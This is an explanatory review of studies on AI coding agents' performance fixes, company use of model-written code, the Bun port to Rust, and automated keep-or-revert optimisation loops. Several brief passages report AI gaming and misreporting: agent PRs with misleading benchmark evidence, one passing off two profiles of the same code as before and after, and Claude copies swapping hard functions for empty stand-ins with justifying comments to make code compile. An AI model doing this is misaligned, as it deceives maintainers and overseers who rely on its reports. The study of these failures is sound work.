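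The researchers checked whether the merged fixes preserved behaviour by generating tests for the changed lines and running them on the code from before and after each fix. The outputs differed for 24 fixes. The difference was intended or harmless in ten of these, but the other 14 changed the software's behaviour in a way the PR didn't mention. Ten of those 14 made the function fail or return a different result on inputs it is supposed to handle.

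A fix can speed up code and still be wrong. In the Java library java-util, an agent replaced a search through every key in a small table with a binary search, which repeatedly halves a sorted list. The new version was 9% slower on four keys and 4.8 times as fast on 600. But it could miss a key if someone had added the keys in descending order, a bug the project later fixed. Another merged fix changed a rate limiter, which blocks clients that send too many requests. With more than 1,024 active clients, the new version let a blocked client through.

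The study doesn't report how many of the 18 fixes that worked also preserved behaviour. Only 16 of the 30 had no unmentioned change, so at most 16 did both.

The tests that came with the merged fixes would rarely have revealed these problems. In 17 of the 28 cases where the tests could run on the old code, the old code passed, so passing them didn't show that the fix was present. Only two fixes had a test that the old code failed because it was too slow. In one PR that the researchers ran, Copilot had added a test that allowed 100 milliseconds to process 100 file paths, but the old code already took only about 0.04 milliseconds.

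### Why the samples give no population rate

The two samples can't show what share of all closed fixes deliver, because neither represents its whole group. If both did, the share would be about 45%, since 57% of closed fixes are merged, and 60% of the merged fixes and 26% of the rejected ones would deliver.

The rejected sample leaves out most rejected fixes, because only about a fifth of them reported a measurement. For 16 of the 23 in the sample, the agent also had to write its own workload, which may have missed the situation the fix was meant for. The merged sample contains only fixes that change a test, build with the available tools, and run without a network, graphics processor, user interface or database. This favours small, self-contained changes, whose gains disappear most easily, so the researchers think nine failures out of 30 may overstate the failure rate among merged fixes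 generally.

The samples are also small. Even if both were random, the 95% confidence intervals would run from about 42% to 75% for merged fixes and from 13% to 46% for rejected ones. And because the two samples had different standards for success, the gap between them doesn't measure how well maintainers pick out the fixes that work. The results still establish that people merge some performance fixes that don't improve performance and reject some that do.

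### Agents' and people's performance PRs

Peng, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?*, extended the search of AIDev's 2,807 repositories to June 2026. They found 1,130 usable performance PRs by agents. For each week, they then randomly drew as many PRs by people, leaving out any with visible signs of AI help. People had merged 54.4% of the agents' PRs and 73.3% of the human ones by the time of the study. (Open PRs count as not merged here, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the 57% above.)

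Drawing PRs from the same weeks accounts for changes over time, but not for differences between projects, programming languages or authors. Part of the gap could come from the projects the agents work on. Their PRs were also larger, with a median of 130.5 changed lines compared with 81. Both groups made similar kinds of optimizations.

In the study, agents and people gave some evidence for the claims in their PRs about equally often (82.3% and 80.6% of PRs). Among the PRs with evidence, benchmarks were the main evidence in 46.1% of the agents' PRs and 57.2% of the people's. Agents relied more often than people on an argument from the code alone, for example that the new version makes fewer passes over the data.

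That difference disappeared over time. Among PRs that included evidence in the second quarter of 2025, benchmarks were the main evidence in 31.6% of those by agents and 49.4% of those by people. A year later, the figures were 60.1% and 58.7%. These figures only describe the evidence included in PRs, so they don't show that the gap in merge rates has closed.

Peng and colleagues used language models to label the evidence and didn't run any of the code, so their study doesn't show that the benchmarks are sound. They warn that agents may have learned to write convincing benchmark reports without measuring any better. In the sample that Qi and colleagues ran, one rejected PR presented two profiles as before and after its change, but both came from the same version of the code. The change made the benchmark 57 times slower.

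Matching human practice is a fairly low standard for agents, because people's evidence is often thin too. In both groups, the researchers' text search found a performance figure in only about half of the PRs with evidence. Caching usually speeds up a program by using more memory, but only 17 of the 96 caching and buffering PRs that reported a gain in speed or data traffic also reported using more memory.

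### What a rejection shows

In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) tested whether the PRs people reject contain faulty code. They started with 11,048 closed agent PRs in projects with at least 500 stars, removed those that only bots had reviewed, and read a sample of 353 rejected PRs and 364 merged ones.

| What the rejected PR shows | PRs | Share |
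|---|---|---|
| A clear failure by the agent, such as failed tests or a reviewer's comment that the change doesn't work | 126 | 35.7% |
| A cause in the project's workflow, such as a duplicate, a replacement or inactivity | 110 | 31.2% |
| No visible reason | 117 | 33.1% |

Agent failures account for at least 35.7% of these rejections, and would account for 69% if the agent was also at fault in every unexplained case. A missing reason doesn't mean the change was good, and most of the rejected speed claims that Qi and colleagues tested were wrong.

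The share also varies by agent. It was 47.8% for Codex but 24.2% for Devin, which automatically closes its PRs after a week without activity. Nakashima and colleagues read 109 rejected PRs from each of five agents and 109 from people, and attributed 32.1% of Devin's rejections to inactivity. They also found PRs that nobody had meant to merge, including one whose author wrote that it was just an experiment to see how Copilot would do.

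Pull requests from people are also often rejected without explanation. Nakashima and colleagues found no explanation for 69.0% of rejected agent PRs and 62.4% of rejected human PRs. They identified bugs or broken compatibility as the main reason for about 1% of rejections in both groups, far below the 35.7% reported by Peralta and colleagues. Nakashima and colleagues relied on what people wrote in the discussion, while Peralta and colleagues also counted failed automatic tests and excluded PRs reviewed only by bots. The estimated share of rejections due to faulty code therefore depends heavily on what researchers count as evidence of a fault.

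Merged PRs also need careful interpretation, because people may have helped fix them before the merge. In 15.4% of the merged PRs that Peralta and colleagues read, a reviewer had either prompted the agent to revise its work or edited it themselves. The share was 59% for Copilot and one in 167 for Codex.

### What predicts a merge

The best predictor of whether people merge an agent's performance fix is how often earlier decisions on other agent PRs in the same repository ended in a merge. Qi and colleagues found that people merged 33% of the performance fixes in repositories where that rate was at most 40%, and 84% where it was above 90%.

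The agent's own record in the repository shows a similar pattern, and largely measures the same history:

| Earlier PRs by the same agent | Performance fixes merged |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Some, but none merged | 31% |
| 1–4 merged | 51% |
| 5–19 merged | 58% |
| 20 or more merged | 70% |

An agent's repeated success in a repository doesn't prove that maintainers judge agents by reputation, because the code may suit the agent or the tests may be good. Where operators merge their own agents' work, the merge history partly reflects the operators' habits.

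By comparison, the researchers found little sign that evidence about a fix affected whether people merged it. People merged 51% of the fixes that came with a performance test or benchmark and 58% of those that changed no tests. Merged fixes were also slightly less likely than rejected ones to include a measurement (15% compared with 20%), though this difference mostly reflects which agents wrote them.

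The type of optimization also matters less than the raw merge rates suggest. Opu, Asaduzzaman and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Agentic AI Systems Address Performance Optimizations?*, found that people rejected 36.5% of agents' performance PRs and 22.7% of their other PRs. Changes to user interfaces had an especially low merge rate, and low-level changes, such as those to compilers, had a high one. But Codex wrote more than 90% of the low-level PRs, and its PRs have a high merge rate in general. When Qi and colleagues classified the optimizations by hand, only those that deferred work had a clearly different merge rate, at 40%.

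Deletions made up 26% of the changed lines in merged fixes, compared with 15% in rejected ones. The difference also appeared for each of the three main agents and among fixes to the same repository. Fixes that replace old code seem to be merged more often than those that add a new cache or helper beside it.

Some differences between merged and rejected fixes are visible in the code and its description. The researchers gave a Claude Opus model 40 pairs of fixes and asked which fix in each pair it would merge. Each pair had one merged and one rejected fix by the same agent in the same repository. The model chose the merged fix in 33 pairs, usually because that fix was simpler and its claims were more modest. However, the model may have seen these public pull requests in training, and reviewers may have already improved some of the merged fixes.

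Permission to merge also explains much of the gap between agents and people. Qi and colleagues compared 1,059 agent PRs, almost all by Devin, with 953 human PRs from the same five repositories in the first half of 2025, covering all kinds of changes, not just performance.

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 41% | 80% |
| Approved by someone other than the author | 35% | 53% |
| Merged, if approved | 95% | 96% |
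| Merged, if not approved | 12% | 61% |
| Merged by someone other than the author | 39% | 35% |

Human authors often merged their own PRs without anyone's approval, which Devin's bot account couldn't do. If we count only merges by someone other than the author, agents did about as well as people. In airbyte, one of the five repositories, other people approved only 17 of the 162 human PRs, but 152 were merged.

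Agents got fewer approvals, and in crewAI even a good change could go unapproved. Devin proposed deleting two lines that, according to the PR's description, sent the results of each tool to the language model twice. An automated review appeared within two minutes, nobody approved the PR, and Devin closed it eight days later for inactivity. Four weeks after that, a developer opened a PR that deleted the same two lines. A colleague approved it in seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes later.

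## Model-written changes inside companies

Companies run much of the software they write, so they can see what a change does in daily use. Google has published the most useful account, which covers thousands of model-written optimizations in its data centres. Most other company data show only the number of changes, not their effects.

### Google's code optimizer

*ECO* (Lin, Maas and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that finds and fixes known kinds of waste in Google's C++ code. One kind involves vectors, lists that grow as a program adds items. When a vector runs out of space, the program has to move everything in it to a larger block of memory. A programmer who knows the final size can avoid this with one line that reserves enough space at the start.

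ECO works in seven steps:

1. It searches the history of Google's code for commits that engineers described as speed-ups, and builds a catalogue of wasteful patterns and their fixes from about 55,000 of them.
2. A profiler samples the programs running across Google's data centres. ECO uses the samples to pick out costly functions, typically those that take between 0.1% and 25% of a program's processor time. It skips widely shared libraries, which engineers have usually optimized already. This leaves more than 10 million candidates.
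3. It turns each function into a list of numbers, so that similar functions get similar numbers, and retrieves the 500 closest matches to a past example. It then ranks them by how closely their text, data types and loops match.
4. A language model writes the edit. For the published evaluation this was Gemini Pro 1.0, with extra training on Google's own code.
5. ECO builds the program and runs every test that the edit could affect. If something fails, it tries to repair the edit, and otherwise drops it. The model then checks its own work against a list of common errors.
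6. An engineer responsible for the code accepts or rejects the change.
7. As the new version spreads through the data centres, the profiler tracks its use of resources. Google rolls the change back if it causes a regression.

ECO relies on patterns that have helped before and on measurement after the change is live. Unlike search systems such as Google's AlphaEvolve, it doesn't time competing versions of an edit before picking one.

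More than 6,400 of its commits have landed, and Google rolled back fewer than 0.5% of them. Lin and colleagues describe three of the patterns in detail and measure savings in normalized cores, each equal to the computing power of one processor core on a reference machine.

| | Needless copies | Repeated lookups in a map | No space reserved for a vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes generated | 4,959 | 1,421 | 4,035 |
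| Failed automatic checks | 16% | 37% | 20% |
| Rejected by a reviewer | 36% | 47% | 23% |
| Landed without discussion | 40% | 5% | 41% |
| Landed after discussion | 7% | 10% | 16% |
| Landed, then rolled back | 0.14% | 0.12% | 0.16% |
| Savings (normalized cores) | 331,000 | 125,000 | 618,000 |

Google merged about 46% of these changes and later rolled back about 0.3% of those. Reviewers rejected roughly a third of all the changes ECO generated, even after the tests and the model's own review.

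The changes to maps did worst because they require more reasoning. A map stores values under keys, and in C++ looking up a missing key with square brackets creates an entry, which starts at zero if the value is a number. Suppose a program keeps the smallest value seen for each key. The original code checks whether the key exists and, if not, stores the new value. A shorter version that always stores the smaller of the old and new values looks equivalent, but when the key is missing it compares the new value with zero and stores zero if that is smaller.

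Reviewers made mistakes too. In one case, ECO correctly removed a repeated lookup, but the team instead used a different function that the reviewer preferred. Processor use rose sharply, and Google had to roll the change back.

The savings are large and come from real workloads, which makes them the best evidence so far that many accepted changes can together be beneficial. The exact amount is less certain, and nobody outside Google can check the figures. Lin and colleagues put the total at several hundred thousand normalized cores, but the three figures in the table add up to more than a million. The profiler also links savings to a change by their timing, but other changes often reach the same programs in the same weeks.

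The rollback rate doesn't measure the share of landed changes that saved anything, because a change that passes review but saves nothing can stay in the code indefinitely. The paper reports savings by pattern, so a few changes to very busy functions could account for much of the total.

ECO achieved this with a weak model. On three small test programs that the researchers wrote, an expert's edits gave speed-ups of 3.59, 1.22 and 1.82 times. The model's median speed-up was between 0.99 and 1.22 times, depending on the program and prompt style, and its worst edits made a program more than ten times slower. ECO's advantage is coverage, because no team of experts could read 10 million functions. It also handles code that simpler tools miss. Of six common situations where reserving space for a vector helps, ECO fixed all six, while the standard rule-based checker, Clang-Tidy, reliably fixed one.

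Lin and colleagues estimate that the model costs only about $3,000 for 10,000 commits, even at the prices of a much newer model. But the easy fixes are running out. The remaining opportunities need more complex edits, and the search now returns more code that looks wasteful but isn't. As described in the first section, the hit rate falls as software improves, so Google has added agents that check candidates before ECO edits them.

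### Twice as many pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business-software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026.

The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate AI's contribution, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI tools, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily to use it, and the estimate was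 smaller under some stricter methods.

The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The extra output went mainly into newer code. Starting to use AI raised a developer's output by about 44% in repositories created since 2022, but only by about 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase could be chance. The older code includes a large Ruby program from 2012, so the gain was smaller where one would expect the software to be harder to change. The newer repositories also use different programming languages, which may explain part of the gap.

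People now check much less of the work:

| Share of pull requests | Early in the study | Late in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 91% | 85% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who left a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests that weren't merged rose from 9% to 15%, although He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat. Model-written pull requests were merged about as often as others by the same developer in the same month.

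*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public repositories from 224 organizations, most of them AI developers. By the end of the study period, 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI use. Someone other than the author had reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without such traces, and the rate for those with traces was typically 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the analysis weights results by contributor, so it may have more to do with which contributors use AI than with how reviewers treat AI's work. Among "fleet operators", who run many agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30% later, or to 40% counting only repositories active throughout.

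### What a flat revert rate shows

As AI use grew at the company that He and colleagues studied, a slightly smaller share of pull requests were reverts, which undo earlier changes. Reverts per developer rose about 1.4-fold, while all pull requests rose about 1.8-fold.

For a bad change to end in a revert, someone has to notice the harm, trace it to that change, and decide to undo it instead of repairing it. The share of changes that people revert is therefore roughly

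(share that do harm) × (share of those that someone traces) × (share of those that people undo).

Suppose 10% of changes do harm, and people identify half of the harmful ones and revert a fifth of those they identify. The revert rate is 1%. If the share of harmful changes doubles to 20%, and people identify only a quarter of them and still revert a fifth of those, the revert rate is still 1%. This could plausibly happen at a company where people read far less of the code than before.

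Counting reverts can also miss changes that bring no benefit, like nine of the 30 merged performance fixes that Qi and colleagues ran. Gradual damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain, rarely leads to a revert either.

A flat rate is still some evidence, because if model-written changes had started to crash the company's product every week, engineers would probably have noticed and undone many of them. Similarly, He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality but can't rule out gradual harm. Google's low rollback rate for ECO is stronger evidence against slowdowns, because automatic alerts cover the functions where speed matters.

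He and colleagues also checked whether model-written changes led to more repairs. In the week after merging a model-written pull request, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging a pull request that wasn't model-written. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open one that added a feature. So people were more active in general after merging model-written code, with no clear sign of extra repair work. The test is fairly imprecise because the researchers couldn't tell whether a fix touched the same files as the earlier change.

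They also found that pull requests labelled as model-written were about 6 percentage points less likely than others to undo an earlier change. This figure doesn't measure how often people later undo model-written changes.

### From code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) study later stages of getting code to users. They combined GitHub records for more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had access to AI.

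Developers who had adopted all the main kinds of tool, including agents that work unattended, wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code. They made 2.8 times as many commits and 2.5 times as many pull requests. But they published only 1.3 times as many releases, the numbered versions that projects offer to users.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with bottlenecks. People still have to review changes and decide what to ship, and extra code can't easily replace that work. Economists describe how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, which the researchers estimate at 0.25, a low value. In a simplified version with a single stage and equal weights, if *X* is the amount of code and *H* the amount of human effort, both set to 1 at the start, output is

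(½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

If human effort stays the same, 2.8 times as much code raises output by 24%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. The researchers derived the 0.25 figure from the same falling pattern it is meant to explain, so its close fit doesn't prove that human review causes the pattern.

Releases are also an imperfect measure of output. A project that publishes a new version every month may put more into each one without publishing more often, in which case the 30% understates the gain. Demirer and colleagues therefore counted new applications in four online stores as well. New apps increased sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, mildly on Google Play, and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, didn't rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need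 longer to find them, but we can't tell which from the data. The study also leaves out software that companies build for their own use, such as the code that ECO edits.

### How much code models write

Companies including Anthropic and Google publish the share of their code that models write. This share indicates how widely people use the tools, but it doesn't measure whether the software got better, because a helpful change counts the same as one that does nothing or causes an undiscovered fault.

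The share of changes written by models can also rise much faster than output. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests labelled as model-written went from almost zero to about 90%, while output per developer rose by 46% in the researchers' main estimate. Much of the model-written code must have replaced code that people would have written anyway. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognize model-written code in more than 30 million GitHub commits. They estimate that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States, and that this has raised developers' output of code by 3.6%.

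The share of lines written by models is even harder to interpret, because models tend to write more lines per pull request. After the target was announced at the company, the median model-written pull request changed 66 lines, compared with 41 for the others. If half of a team's pull requests came from models and each was the median size for its group, models would account for 62% of the changed lines. A timed test, such as the one in which Anthropic asks its models to speed up training code, comes much closer to measuring benefit.

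### The Bun port

One of the largest single changes that models have made to working software is the translation of Bun into the programming language Rust. Bun runs programs written in JavaScript, the main language of websites, outside a browser. Users download it more than 22 million times a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner did the translation in May 2026, using an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

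Bun had a long history of memory errors. Some made it use memory it had already released, which can crash a program, and others made it keep memory it no longer needed. Bun was originally written in Zig, which leaves much of the memory management to the programmer, while Rust's compiler catches many of these errors before a program can run. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner estimated that a small team would need a full year to rewrite them by hand.

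He asked for a mechanical translation that kept the same structure and behaviour, and had Claude write a guide for converting Zig patterns into Rust. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of Claude worked in parallel on all 1,448 files. One copy translated a file, two others looked for faults, and another corrected them. The reviewing copies saw only the change, not the first copy's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong.

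In one case, the new code called an outside library to close a connection and then immediately released the connection's memory. The library closes connections a moment after the call, so it would have used the released memory and then released it again. The Rust compiler accepted the code, but a copy of the model reviewing it caught the error.

Sumner had to fix the process several times. Copies of Claude overwrote one another's work until he banned some commands. When he asked for code that compiled, they replaced difficult functions with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

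Splitting the new code into separate parts exposed about 16,000 compiler errors, which the models also fixed. The next step was to pass Bun's own tests, which contain about a million checks. They are written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so they could run unchanged on the new version. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. After 11 days and 6,502 commits, every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

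When Sumner merged the port, he reported that it had fixed several memory leaks, made the program 3–8 megabytes smaller, and left benchmark speeds the same or better, according to a copy of his note on bubbles.town. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, has run on the new version since 17 June. Sumner says that it starts 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise hardly anyone noticed the switch. Willison (2026) found a Bun version number in his copy of Claude Code that was newer than any public release, which supports the claim that Anthropic is using the port but doesn't show how well the port works.

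This is good evidence that models can change a very large program without obviously breaking it, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The old version defined the right behaviour for every input, and few projects have such thorough tests. Sumner also watched the work for most of the 11 days and corrected the process whenever it went wrong. This is also only one success, reported by an employee of the company that makes the model, so it can't show how often such projects succeed.

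The port's main aim was to reduce memory errors, which it has only partly achieved. The new code still has sections marked "unsafe", where the Rust compiler doesn't enforce all of its memory rules. Sumner planned to reduce their use after the next release. Failure records from before and after the switch are needed to tell whether users now have fewer crashes and leaks. The tests can't show this, because Bun had those memory errors while it was using the same tests.

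## Automated search that keeps or reverts each change

Automated search records the changes that failed, which company records and merged pull requests mostly leave out. A program prompts a model for a change, measures the result, and logs it whether or not the change helped. The log therefore shows what share of the proposed changes the search kept.

### The keep-or-revert loop

The best-known example is autoresearch, which Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees and now an independent researcher, used it to improve nanochat, his open-source code for training small language models. The agent may edit a single file, and VibeCodeHQ describes how it works:

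1. The agent runs the unmodified code once to get a starting score.
2. It makes one change and saves it as a commit.
3. It trains a small model with the new code for five minutes.
4. It reads the score, which is the average number of bits the trained model would need to encode each byte of text it hasn't seen. Lower is better.
5. If the score beats the best so far, the change stays. Otherwise the agent restores the previous version.
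6. It logs the result and starts again from step 2, until someone stops it.

Most proposals can fail without doing any harm, because the agent undoes them. What matters is how many trials each success takes. If every trial succeeds independently with probability *h*, the hit rate, the expected number of trials up to the first success is

*h* + 2*h*(1 − *h*) + 3*h*(1 − *h*)² + … = 1/*h*.

At a 3% hit rate, one success takes about 33 trials on average, or just under three hours at five minutes each. The same hit rate would be impractical if every trial took a week of training or an hour of a maintainer's time. Luck also matters in short runs, since even 100 trials at 3% have about a 5% chance of producing no success.

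### What autoresearch found

Karpathy let the agent run for two days. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, according to Kahn (2026) in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*. That is about 3%, the figure used in the first section's example. An earlier run kept 15 of 83 changes, or 18%, according to *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* from Garry's List.

Some of the 20 changes corrected oversights. The code for attention, the part of a language model that weighs earlier words against each other, lacked a scaling factor. A group of parameters called value embeddings had no regularization, which keeps a model from fitting its training text too closely. Many of the other changes adjusted numerical settings, and Karpathy has said the agent tends to make such adjustments unless instructed otherwise.

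The agent had searched on a 12-layer model, and Karpathy then applied the changes to a 24-layer one. The nanochat *Leaderboard* measures how long eight GPUs take to train a model that beats GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on a set of 22 tests. That time fell 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, according to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat’s leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026).

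This transfer is the strongest part of the result, because the search had never used the larger model. Selecting on a noisy score will keep some changes that were merely lucky. If none of the 700 changes had any effect and the loop compared each new score with the best so far, the first change would set a new best half of the time, the second a third of the time, and so on, adding up to about six false successes. Such luck wouldn't make a different model train 11% faster. But the result doesn't show how many of the 20 changes contributed, since 20 equal gains of 0.6% would produce the same total as five larger gains and 15 changes that did nothing.

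The code also still had room for improvement. nanochat's list of records starts at 3.04 hours in late January 2026, and the record had fallen to 2.76 hours a week later, before Karpathy used autoresearch. A 24-layer model that trains in two hours is still tiny by commercial standards, so the transfer doesn't show that the same changes would help the largest models.

In a second round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in another project that trains small models quickly. This time the agent tuned settings and also wrote some new components, including one that mixes information from the previous word into the current one. Together the two rounds cut the time from 2.02 to 1.65 hours, according to Apidog's *Train Your Own ChatGPT*.

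### Replications and criticism

Tobias Lütke, the head of the e-commerce company Shopify, ran autoresearch overnight on a model trained on company data. Kahn reports that Lütke claimed a 19% performance gain after 37 experiments. Lütke then used a variant of autoresearch on Liquid, the template engine he first wrote in 2005, which Shopify uses to turn templates into web pages. In a pull request quoted by Willison, he combined dozens of small optimizations and claimed 53% faster processing and 61% fewer memory allocations.

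Liquid is the more useful case because it is old, working software rather than a small training script. But both figures come from Lütke, and people are more likely to post about a search that worked than one that found nothing.

hopechong (2026), in *Scaling Karpathy's Autoresearch*, gave the agent a cluster. With 16 GPUs it could test about a dozen changes at once, and it matched the result of a single GPU in roughly an eighth of the time. It therefore used about twice as much computing for the same progress. Some loss is likely when trials run side by side, because the agent can't use the result of one to choose the next.

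Critics said that Karpathy had reinvented AutoML, methods that Google, Microsoft and others have used for years to search automatically for good model designs and settings. Karpathy replied that the older methods are far weaker, because a language model can write arbitrary code and learn from earlier experiments. A conventional tuning program could probably have found many of the first round's changes, perhaps in fewer trials, but it could not have produced the second round's new components unless somebody had listed them as options. Nobody seems to have compared the two methods on nanochat with the same budget, which would show how much the language model adds.

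Another objection is that testing each change in a five-minute run favors changes that help early in training, even if they do harm later. The two-hour runs on the larger model showed no net harm from the 20 changes combined, but harm could still appear in longer training on much larger models.

### Returns fall during a run

Searches find the easy improvements first. *Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026) measured this in the public logs of AutoSOTA, a system in which agents try to improve the code behind published machine-learning papers. In the first two rounds of a run, 70% of the proposed changes improved the score, compared with 43% from the sixth round on. The average gain from a successful change fell from 3.6% to 0.3%.

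If a failed change only uses up its trial, the expected gain per trial is the success rate times the average gain per success. It falls from 2.5% to 0.13%, about twentyfold, mostly because successful changes bring smaller gains. A search can therefore keep finding improvements fairly often long after it has stopped being worth the money.

The 43% may also be too high. Ji and Ding counted any improvement in the score as a success, and when gains average 0.3%, random variation can easily produce some of them. AutoSOTA's rates are much higher than autoresearch's 3%, but the two searches worked on different code, and Karpathy's agent tried many more changes on a single program.

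A much larger experiment shows a similar slowdown. The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as quickly as possible. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) tested 18 models on a version that counts training steps instead of time, in 153 runs of up to about eight days without internet access or human help. The models started from code that needed 3,290 steps. The best run, by Anthropic's Fable 5, saved 280 steps in the first day, then took more than seven more days to save another 284. GPT-5.6 Sol saved 130 steps in its first day and 118 in the next five.

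The models differed more in how they handled results than in their ideas. Weaker ones often dropped an idea after one bad trial, even when their own faulty code had caused the failure. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique this way. A failed trial shows only that one version of a change didn't work on one version of the code, but the simple loop has no way to return to a rejected change.

Changes can also stop helping after the loop has accepted them. The strongest models re-tested the changes they had kept by removing one component at a time. Kimi K3 deleted two mechanisms behind its previous record because a later change had made them useless. In an earlier set of runs, Prime Intellect removed kept components one by one and improved the best recipe by about 20 steps, because some of the components were harmful. These checks took only about 5% of the training runs. Their results are direct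 evidence that accepted changes can include harmful ones even while overall performance keeps improving.

The simple loop also has the opposite weakness. If two changes improve the code together but each makes it worse alone, the loop reverts both. Late in its run, Fable 5 began testing such pairs deliberately.

### Predicting which change will work

As successes get rarer, knowing which proposed change to try becomes more valuable. Ji and Ding, at the Chinese technology company Tencent, tested whether models can predict which change will improve the score. They used the AutoSOTA logs to build 296 pairs of changes to the same version of the same code, only one of which had improved the score. For each change, a model saw a description, how to implement it, and a reason it might help, which a separate model had written without knowing the results.

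Models tend to favour whichever option comes first, so each judge saw every pair in both orders, and its answer counted only if it was the same both times. Averaged over three models, the judges were right on 79.5% of the pairs they decided, compared with 50% for guessing. This is surprisingly good given that Microsoft employees failed to predict the results of website experiments, although choosing the better of two changes is easier than guessing one of three outcomes.

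Ji and Ding added 70 pairs in which both changes had worked and the judge had to pick the larger gain. Over all 366 pairs, accuracy fell from 82.8% at the start of a search to 56.9% once the code already contained three or more successful changes. The judges gave a consistent answer on 76% of the early pairs and 85% of the late ones, so they didn't become more cautious as their accuracy fell.

Information about earlier trials restored most of the lost accuracy, and its form mattered:

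| What the judge saw about earlier trials | Late pairs decided | Correct, if decided |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% | 56.9% |
| The full history | 80% | 70.8% |
| The model's own reflections on the history | 90% | 74.1% |
| A summary of the history | 78% | 80.9% |
| Only similar changes, and whether each worked | 77% | 83.5% |

The difference between the last two rows may be too small to matter in practice. Adding explanations of why earlier changes had failed lowered accuracy from 83.5% to 80.6%, perhaps because many of the explanations were wrong.

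A simple rule against repeating failures would not have been enough. Ji and Ding tried one that picked whichever change was less similar to past failures. It was right on only 47.8% of the late pairs it decided, though there were just 23 of these. In one search, lowering a setting called weight decay from 0.2 to 0.15 made the model worse, while raising it in three steps to 0.35 helped each time. The rule would steer the search away from the increase because changing weight decay in either direction looks similar to it.

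### Rehearse over 4,000 training runs

Ji and Ding then built this judgement into the loop and called the result Rehearse. At each step the agent proposes five changes. The model compares every pair in both orders, using the record of similar earlier changes, and only the winner gets a training run. They tested it on nanochat and two other programs, one that classifies small images (CIFAR-10) and one that forecasts a time series (ETTh1). Each version of the loop ran five times on a program, with 100 training runs each time, for a total of 4,000.

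| Average improvement after 100 training runs | nanochat (loss) | CIFAR-10 (accuracy) | ETTh1 (error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose one change and run it | 7.1% | 2.10% | 40.1% |
| Propose five and run the first | 6.9% | not tested | not tested |
| Propose five and run the model's choice | 8.4% | not tested | not tested |
| The same, with similar earlier changes (Rehearse) | 10.7% | 2.85% | 54.0% |

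Asking for more ideas had no effect alone. Choosing between them helped, and the record of earlier changes helped more. Rehearse needed roughly 40% fewer training runs to match the ordinary loop's final result, reaching it after 54 runs on CIFAR-10 and 63 on ETTh1. It ended ahead in nine of the ten comparisons on those two programs.

Five repeats is a small sample, and much of Rehearse's early lead on nanochat came from one change, a smaller batch size, which it tended to find sooner. The improvements are also in the same scores that the loops used to choose changes, which inflates the measured gains of any search that reuses one small test set. This affects both loops, so it is more reason to doubt the size of the gains than the ranking of the two loops. The budget also counts training runs but not the 20 comparisons before each one. Those comparisons add little time to a half-hour training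 run, as on nanochat, but they would add a lot if each trial took a second.

A good judge can't make up for a lack of good proposals. Five independent proposals include at least one good change 94% of the time when the hit rate is 43%, but only 14% of the time when it is 3%. At 3%, a search that tried only a perfect judge's pick from each five would still need about seven trials per success, compared with 33 without a judge. Ji and Ding measured their judges on code where 43% or more of the changes worked, and nobody has shown that judges are as accurate when only one change in 35 works.

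### AlphaEvolve and populations of programs

A loop that keeps only the best version can get stuck when every small change makes the code worse, even if a quite different program would be better. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, partly avoids this by keeping many programs. People supply a starting program, mark the parts that may change, and write an evaluator, a program that runs each candidate and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve picks a few programs from its collection, shows them to Google's Gemini models with their scores, and asks for edits. The evaluator scores the new program, which can join the collection and serve as the starting point for later edits. A program that isn't the best can stay in the collection if it differs usefully from the others.

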